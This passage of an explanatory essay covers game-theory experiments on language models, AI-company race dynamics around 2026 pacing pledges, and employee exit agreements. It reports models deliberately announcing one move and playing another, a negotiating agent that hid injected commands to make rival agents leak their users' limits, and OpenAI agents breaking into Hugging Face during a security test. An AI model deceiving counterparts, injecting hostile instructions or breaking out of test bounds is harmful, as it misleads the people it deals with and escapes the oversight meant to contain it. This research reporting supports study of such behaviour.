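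Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the exception. It cooperated more often after the other player defected (22% of the time) than after the other player cooperated (14%). At those rates, a player that always defected would average 1.9 points a round against it, and one that always cooperated would average 0.4.

A company's earlier models are a poor guide to how often its later ones will cooperate. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If a business upgrades its purchasing agent, the new version could therefore treat suppliers quite differently.

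Models that otherwise looked similar behaved differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, so an opponent who expected this could have defected in that round, gaining 2 points and making Claude lose 3.

Affonso suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for the Claude models, but accepts that they may instead not reason backwards from the last round. The strongest models also played only against fixed programs, and played each program only once in each game. Since some of those programs always defect, Claude's 57% cooperation rate in the last round may only mean that it kept cooperating with programs that had cooperated until then.

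Other recent experiments also find that models lean towards cooperation. *Not a Monolith* (2026) had models write complete strategies, which then competed as programs in simulated populations. When the starting mix was balanced, cooperative strategies did best for both Chinese and Western models, although the Chinese models differed from one another. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), four of five openly available models cooperated more than people did when partners kept changing. Keeping the same partner made people cooperate more, as theory predicts, but made the models on the whole cooperate slightly less.

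Some of this behaviour has little to do with strategy. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or 10, which leaves every threshold for d unchanged. The three older models they tested still changed how much they cooperated. The models also played differently in Vietnamese than in English, and defected more often as a known last round approached.

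### Broken promises and shared funds

Models that can communicate can also mislead each other. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model made a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move.

The clearest exploitation came in a game about sharing a restaurant bill. Each diner orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and the group splits the bill equally. A diner always scores more by ordering the expensive meal, but everyone scores 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one.

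| Group | The single Llama 4 Maverick averaged | The other four averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with four copies of GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama with four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned less than they did from the first round, and the gap had not closed after ten. It did even worse when it announced its order after hearing everyone else's. The others earned more than they would have if everyone had ordered the expensive meal, but less than the 3 they could all have earned by keeping their word.

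When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played each other, neither exploited the other. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive meal, but they were no more cooperative than before.

A model that keeps its word in one game may not keep it in another. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the lowest effort by any player determines everyone's reward, but it broke 62% of them in a game where someone has to volunteer to give up some of their own payoff for the group. GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97% of its announcements, depending on the game. In the games with the most broken promises, the models had nearly always stated in their private plans that they intended to break them. Large differences in payoff appeared mainly in the restaurant game, so the result may not extend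 to cases where a trusting player's loss is less directly the others' gain.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested newer models in a game like the climate negotiations that Milinski and colleagues studied with students. As in that study, each of six players starts with 40 units, and the target for the common fund after ten rounds is 20 per player. If the group misses the target, everyone loses what they have kept with probability p, which in this version varies from 0 to 1. If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain, while if no one pays, each keeps an average of 40(1 − p), so the group should reach the target only if p is above 1/2.

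Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, even though paying then could not benefit anyone. When asked separately which plan earned more at a given risk, three models mostly answered correctly, yet their payments hardly changed with the risk.

Grok 4.20 was the easiest to exploit. It usually paid about 35 units and kept paying after the fund had reached its target. When grouped with five copies of Grok, GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units on average. This left it with 29.5 units when the group succeeded, compared with the 20 it would have had if everyone had paid an equal share.

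Some models limited their losses. When grouped with five programs that never contributed, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed between 8 and 14 units, then almost stopped once the target was out of reach. Grok and Qwen3-235B each contributed at least 11 more units after that point. A person in the same position might also contribute a little at first to find out what the others will do, but would have no good reason to keep contributing once the fund could no longer succeed.

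Qwen3-235B caused a different problem, because it usually stopped paying in the last round. Groups of six Gemini models always reached the target, but when one Qwen replaced a Gemini, only 11 of 30 groups did. In a simulation where the models that earned the most within a single group of six became more common, Qwen came to dominate. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when chance decided which model took over. A company that picks its agents by comparing their earnings within one small team could likewise end up with agents that make its teams more likely to fail.

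The strongest AI models of late 2026 are newer than any tested in these experiments. Cooperation has changed a lot from one generation to the next, so anyone planning to rely on a particular model should test it in a game that resembles the intended use.

### Bargaining for someone else

An AI agent that negotiates for a user can lose money by revealing the user's limit, giving in to pressure or failing to reach a deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of this, a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

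The agents did reveal their users' limits when an opponent used prompt injection. One competitor's agent hid commands in its messages that made other agents disclose their bargaining positions and strategies. Whenever the other side then proposed worse terms than it had disclosed, the competitor's agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" That agent took the largest share of the gains in the competition.

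The agents on the other side rated the experience afterwards, and the agent that used prompt injection ranked in the bottom 4%. The competition counted ratings as well as money, so its low ratings kept it from winning overall. A user making a single real deal might not care about such ratings. They would matter more if the other side could refuse to deal again, but the experiment covered only one-off negotiations.

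Warm and tough agents succeeded in different ways. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance:

- Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, which had several issues to settle, they also earned more points overall. But when they did reach a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents.
- Dominant agents got more out of the deals they reached, but those deals created less total value. They asked more direct questions and hedged less.

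Whether a warm agent does better than a tough one therefore depends on how much the user loses when a negotiation fails. Suppose a tough agent gains 50 from each deal and reaches one 60% of the time, while a warm agent gains 45 and reaches one 80% of the time. If a failed negotiation leaves the user with nothing, the warm agent averages 36 and the tough one 30. If the user instead has an alternative worth 40, the warm agent averages 44 and the tough one 46.

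The results on toughness suggest that agents concede under pressure, much as people do. This isn't proof, because people who wrote dominant instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

The agent with the best overall results planned thoroughly before it negotiated. Its instructions were to work out its own goals, its acceptable price range, when to walk away and the other side's likely goals, and they included safeguards against disclosing any of this. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the share it took, while the other side rated it among the most pleasant to deal with. So a user's agent can be agreeable without being easy to exploit, if it keeps its limits private.

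How often a model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't predict how hard it bargains. In Affonso's experiments, models that often cooperated demanded about as much as models that rarely did. When models bargained with each other, they demanded between 32% and 51% of the total on average.

### What training contributes

Companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which could plausibly make them easy to exploit. Some evidence supports this. Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, and that all the leading Claude models cooperated at similar rates. This suggests that something in each company's training affects cooperation, but it doesn't identify what. OpenAI presumably wanted GPT-5 Nano to be as helpful as GPT-4o mini, yet the two cooperated at very different rates.

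The instructions a model receives may matter as much as its training. Huynh and colleagues told models that only their own final payoff mattered to them. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 then cut its payments from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok 4.20's payments barely changed. So for some models, pointless generosity seems to be a default that one sentence can remove. Huynh and colleagues mention training as one possible source of this default but did not test it.

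Instructions may also explain why Claude Opus 4.6 looks so cooperative in Affonso's games and so ruthless towards Llama in the restaurant game. Shi and colleagues told every model to "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome". Whatever honesty training these models had received, they still announced one move and played another. Models that bluff in a game may not lie to users, but someone whose agent deals with other companies' agents should not treat those agents' announcements as promises.

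None of these experiments compares the same model before and after training, against opponents that try to exploit the model, so none can isolate the effect of training. Affonso cites a study by Cheung and colleagues, who made a similar comparison for moral choices and found that training on human feedback strengthened the models' biases, including a preference for doing nothing over acting.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives reasons not to generalise from games with current models to more advanced ones. The prisoner's dilemma was probably in current models' training data, they may recognise that they are being tested, and small changes in wording can alter how they play. They are also not very good at pursuing goals, so they may cooperate because they fail to notice a chance to cheat. Training for helpfulness shapes much of their behaviour, and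 companies may train future agents for quite different purposes. The foundation recommends measuring separate properties instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments when it would do better by breaking them, and how easily others can exploit it.

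## Are AI companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and what happened when some moved first?

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, also play a repeated game with each other. Each new model gives rivals a reason to hurry, and hurrying leaves less time to make the next model safe. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of these companies wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. People often call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two other game-theory models fit the companies' statements about equally well, and they have different implications for whether to move first.

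### Three models of the contest

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives your payoff in two possible games.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| You race, the rival slows down | 5 | 2 |
| You slow down, the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

Only the payoff for racing alone differs. It is 5 if racing mainly wins customers, but it might be 2 if the company fears that its own hurried AI could cause a disaster that would hurt the company too. With a payoff of 2, slowing down is the better choice for each company if the chance that its rival slows down is at least 1/2.

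The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that they will all slow down. If one company that keeps racing is enough to spoil the result, and four rivals decide independently, each has to be at least 84% likely to slow down for an even chance that all four do.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game, because when d is high enough, each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to reciprocate. But unlike in a game that is an assurance game from the start, a slowdown in a prisoner's dilemma needs checking for as long as it lasts, because cheating always brings an immediate gain.

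The third model is a race that only one team can win. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let each team choose a safety level s, the chance that its AI causes no disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its skill minus s, and the team with the most progress builds the AI. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, how much the team minds the rival winning.

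Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and let L be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can draw level by choosing s − L. Winning that way is worth s − L to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back only if s is at most L/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without losing its lead. The chance of disaster is then as follows.

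| Leader's advantage | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when more teams join or when teams know more about each other's capabilities. An inspector could therefore do harm by telling rivals how close the race is, even if their safety reports do good.

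A company would call for a joint slowdown under any of these models, so we can't tell from its speeches which one applies. Its response after confirming that a rival has slowed down would be more informative. In an assurance game, it slows down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it keeps racing unless it expects retaliation. In a race for a prize, a follower that has almost caught up cuts its safety measures. Records of how companies allocate computing power would be better evidence of their response than anything their chief executives write.

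In an assurance game, moving first makes sense if others can see the move, because the only obstacle is doubt about whether others will cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first step should be small and easy to withdraw. In a race for a prize, a leader can slow down only as far as its lead allows. A follower may do more good by slowing down, because that widens the lead. At e = 0.5, widening the lead from 0.1 to 0.3 halves the chance of disaster.

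### Earlier promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. It didn't publish how much it had secured or how much its new alignment team would get each year, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the promise. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that, according to people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to 20%.

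Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a policy saying what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, and in 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies that had. The second promise is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limits and does most of the testing itself.

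Several companies have since made their policies depend on what others do. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it said so publicly and judged that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026 and would now delay only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

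Outsiders could read these changes because the policies are public, but couldn't stop them. A safety promise can still be good if it depends on what others do, as tit for tat does. But the clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe only what rivals might lose by being reckless, not what the company would do in return if a rival became more careful.

### What happened in 2026

The July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They gave up little by signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That would be useful in an assurance game, where each company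 needs to know that the others are also willing to coordinate.

OpenAI was the first to slow its training, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. Its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest deployment models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller ones continued.

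*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a coordinated pause with staff. By then OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Holding back a large training run may therefore have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than for a company with computing power to spare.

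The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives embedded evaluators, who come from an outside body such as METR, the kind of ongoing access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
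3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei wrote that the second step needed industry-wide coordination, some of it with government support, and that the third needed global coordination. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

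Altman quickly replied that he agreed the industry should pace the frontier, and said of the evaluators that "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By that night, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the others train on, had objected to a slowdown two days earlier. In a longer reply, Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing does not mean stopping (summarised in Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

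On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Whatever its merits, the suit gives each company a reason not to openly make its plans depend on a rival's.

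In October, Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every developer to agree on one of them.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The company had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that more than 100 technical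 employees were moving from work on new capabilities to projects such as alignment.

Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Reece (2026) points out in *Today's AI safety posts* that it also mentions OpenAI's own training pause and its practice of sharing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. He thinks OpenAI clearly wants Anthropic to share the same figure.

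| Step | Who moved first | Response by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down training | OpenAI, in August | Anthropic delayed a run in November, but did not present this as a reply |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, in September | OpenAI promised to match it the same day |
| Agreed limits on the pace of progress | Amodei proposed them in September | The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support |
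| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic, in November | No known match |
| Limits on superintelligence relative to people | OpenAI proposed them in November | No known match |

Rivals had only five days to respond to the November steps, so the last two rows are weak evidence of their intentions. The September record covers nearly three months, during which the companies readily agreed in public. OpenAI also promised to match the one step that required it to let others in but didn't require it to slow down.

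### Were the moves costly, visible and conditional?

A first move can persuade a ruthless rival if it requires a sacrifice that a company without serious intentions would not make, and if the rival can see the move and would gain by responding in kind.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reached a very different figure for the benefit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its estimates of how far each measure would postpone later milestones:

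| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, and all these figures are uncertain. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If each such delay gains three days, gaining one year would take more than 120 of them.

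But Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A delay can lose a company customers without making anyone much safer. It is credible because of what the company loses, and that is uncertain too. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another said that OpenAI's safety problems had already slowed it by about as much that autumn, in which case Anthropic lost little ground. The staff transfers are better evidence, since a company loses those people's work on its next products.

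Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check whether the delay was real, but rivals and the public still depend on what the evaluators publish. A third commenter argued that a fake pause would be foolish at this stage, because it would lose trust for a minor gain, but that this might change when superintelligence is only months away, which is another case of the last-round problem.

Anthropic didn't offer to extend its delay if others joined, or say that it would end the delay early if they didn't, so a rival's decision made no difference to how long it lasted. A ruthless rival then does best to welcome the delay and keep working. The two wider steps in the September essay do depend on other companies, but the essay doesn't say exactly what each company has to do or by when, so no company can be sure that it is time to act.

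Embedding evaluators is in theory the most useful of these moves, because other promises depend on someone being able to check them. It was also easy for OpenAI to match, at least in words, so its quick promise doesn't show whether it would match a step that required it to give up more.

Amodei gives another reason rivals might follow, which he calls a race to the top. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that earns a bonus of at least 2 for cooperating no longer gains by defecting. Better recruitment might be a large enough bonus if the measure is cheap, but hardly if it means giving up a lead in the market.

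Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy also involves staying at the front of the race to superintelligence, which pushes competitors to move faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He also accepts that a company in second place can encourage good practice, but thinks it would have less influence.

### Should a company stop alone?

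In the autumn of 2026, a dispute broke out over a more drastic first move, which its critic Scott Alexander named SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander wanted to keep open a different plan, in which careful companies build powerful AI with as large a lead as possible, then use that lead to make it safe. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues on economic grounds that safety measures take money and time, which only companies with a lead and some market power can spare. If the leaders paused, Decker argues, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

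This is what the race model predicts when a leader gives up its whole lead. But the same model counts against the attitude behind the plan. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this attitude is much the same as openly nationalist calls to race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get there first. If every company thinks this about itself, each has a high e, and the leader has less room for safety precautions.

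*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited move. A company would announce that it has stopped some or all of its capabilities research, define the pause in its own terms, and move its staff to alignment and products. If others didn't follow, it would resume the research.

Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company stays in front, 60% if it drops out, and 95% if everyone slows down. Stopping for good is then worthwhile only if the others are at least 57% likely to follow. If a temporary pause that the others don't follow lowers the 80% only to 79%, pausing is worthwhile even if they are just over 6% likely to follow. The 80% and 60% come from a commenter's account of how Anthropic might reason, and the 95% and 79% are invented, but the gap between 57% and 6% shows why it matters so much whether a pause can end.

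Rivals can also wait out the limited pause if they expect the company to resume soon whatever they do. The pause needs to last long enough for others to confirm it and respond, and the company has to say what response would lead it to extend the pause.

### Should companies pace themselves?

Critics doubted that companies should set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that sale. The sale went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

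Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors work because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right about enforcement, but evaluators who can't impose penalties can still be useful in a repeated game, because they tell rivals, customers and employees when to retaliate. They can do this only if they are free to publish bad news, and a company that chooses its evaluators and can end their access has some power over them, as bond issuers do over the agencies that rate them.

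*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. There is reason for suspicion, since an agreement to slow down looks much like an agreement to restrict supply, and both can raise profits. An agreement limited to safety tests and the size of training runs would be easier to defend than one that let companies discuss prices or release dates.

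By November Amodei was asking for much of what his critics wanted. His legislative proposals include mandatory testing, embedded evaluators at every frontier company and a government power to block dangerous models, including those used only internally. Lifland supports all three, and thinks the blocking power is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. Such a law would also solve the first-mover problem, because no company would have to slow down before its rivals.

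### The dispute over China

Even if all American companies slowed down together, they would still face Chinese competitors. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Amodei thinks a modest slowdown is compatible with keeping that lead, because the United States can also slow China down by restricting its access to chips.

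Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China doesn't slow down, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The companies can therefore take a few measures that each cause a delay of this size and still be ahead, but an extra two years would use up the whole lead.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it.

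They disagree about how long safety work will take and about which game the two countries are playing. Lifland's plan assumes it may be an assurance game and uses a pause to find out. If the game is instead a race for a prize with high enmity, the pause gives up part of the lead and gains nothing. But restricting chips is also risky. It could convince China that the United States intends to win, which would make any later promise to share the benefits harder to believe. Neither side has strong evidence on how China would respond to a verifiable American pause, because nobody has tried one.

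### How a coordinated pause would work

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that evaluators test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the other developers, who would pause similar work. The developers would then study the problem, add safeguards and resume once they met agreed safety standards. A ruthless company could cheat at any of these steps.

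| Step | How a company could cheat | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Keep its strongest model out of the tests, or make little effort to find what it can do | Evaluators who can see every training run |
| Notification | Delay the report while it builds a lead | Evaluators who report directly to a shared body |
| Pausing | Rename the work, or move computing power to research that the pause doesn't cover | A limit on all computing power used for AI research |
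| Agreeing on safeguards | Insist on safeguards that only it can provide cheaply | Standards set by someone outside the industry |
| Resuming | Prepare the next run in secret and start first | A fixed restart date, with checks before it |

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, all hire the same auditor, or be required to pause by law. Only a law would bind a company that refuses to join. With a shared auditor, rivals don't need to exchange secrets or negotiate directly, which also reduces the antitrust problem.

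The companies' choice of what to measure matters as much as their choice of who measures it. Amodei would block training or deployment when models reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research. Evaluators can count chips and hours, but whether a model is safe enough is a judgment that a ruthless company can dispute for months. OpenAI's proposed limit on how smart AI becomes relative to people would be harder still to enforce without an agreed test.

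False accusations can end an agreement even if no company cheats. Suppose five companies take part and each has a 2% chance every month of being wrongly accused. The chance of at least one false accusation within a year is about 70%, so an agreement that ends at the first accusation would probably collapse in that time. A better rule, in line with the earlier results on noise, is to inspect first, answer a confirmed breach with a limited response such as a matching amount of extra training, and then return to the agreement.

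Companies could begin with a conditional commitment, a promise that binds them only if others do something that can be checked. For example, one company could promise not to start a training run above a certain size before June if evaluators confirm by March that three named rivals have not started one either. If any of them has, the company can start at once. This protects it from slowing down alone, and each rival knows that its own restraint affects whether the company waits.

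Irving warns that such promises are harder to obtain than they look because they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies don't usually do. A rival might split one large training run into several smaller ones, or rent computing power abroad, and the company would have to decide whether this counts as a breach while its staff and investors are pressing it to resume. A company can begin a limited pause on its own terms without making that decision, but it still has to make it when judging whether others have followed.

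## How should AI safety researchers deal with organisations that may exploit them?

Agreements between AI companies need people who can check that the companies keep them. Many of those people are safety researchers who work for the companies or need their permission to study the models. These researchers are also in a repeated game with the companies, usually as the weaker side.

| What researchers give | What they hope to get | How the exchange can become one-sided |
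|---|---|---|
| Labour | Safer models | The company uses the work in its products but ignores findings that would delay a release |
| Credibility | Influence over decisions | The company mentions its safety staff in public but doesn't consult them |
| Information, such as test results | Access to models and computing power | The company learns what it needs and then ends the access |
| Silence about what they know | Pay, shares or continued access | The silence lasts for life, in return for something the researcher had already earned |

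Researchers usually provide labour, credibility and information before they get much in return, and they can't take these back afterwards. But they can break their silence at any time, which gives them lasting leverage and gives a company a reason to secure that silence by contract.

An exchange can also end badly without anyone breaking a contract. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She testified in May 2026 that the company told her at the end of 2024 it was dissolving the team. Its members could look for other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

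### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the shares in the company they had already earned. Simon Willison quotes these terms on his blog from the Vox report that exposed them. Documents Vox published later show that some people had seven days to sign. When one of them refused and took legal advice, the company warned that he might be unable to sell his shares.

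Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the first Vox report, Altman apologised, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained such terms and carried his signature. On 23 May OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where the ban applied to both sides.

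OpenAI had leverage over employees because it controlled shares that often made up most of their expected pay. The company alone could decide to withhold the shares, and employees hadn't known they could lose them.

Secrecy meant the company had little to lose by carrying out its threat. Suppose a former employee's silence is worth 10 to the company, and it loses 1 by carrying out the threat if nobody hears about it. By the earlier formula for threats, the company benefits from making the threat if more than one person in 11 signs. If the press reports every cancellation and the loss rises to 90, the company benefits only if more than nine in ten sign. Vox reported that most people signed, but the company backed down within a week of the first report.

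Several safeguards were missing. Employees had not seen the exit terms before they joined, or had not understood them. No independent person decided who would forfeit shares, and people who signed could not warn those who hadn't yet. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes a remedy for the last problem, in which former employees publicly state that they are free to criticise the company. The idea comes from companies that post a notice saying they have never received a secret order for client data, and remove it if they do. If every former employee who is free to criticise the company says so, others can infer that those who stay silent are probably not free to.

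Confidentiality agreements can also make honest warnings look weak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying news article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Outsiders could not tell whether the signers had little to report or were not free to say more.

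The law gives researchers limited help. Most American whistleblower laws protect private-sector employees who report lawbreaking, but many risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal. California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the danger involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Sayidali and colleagues favour a bill in Congress, not yet law in August 2026, that would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand that OpenAI's agents might break out of a test, as they did in July.

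### The removal and return of Sam Altman

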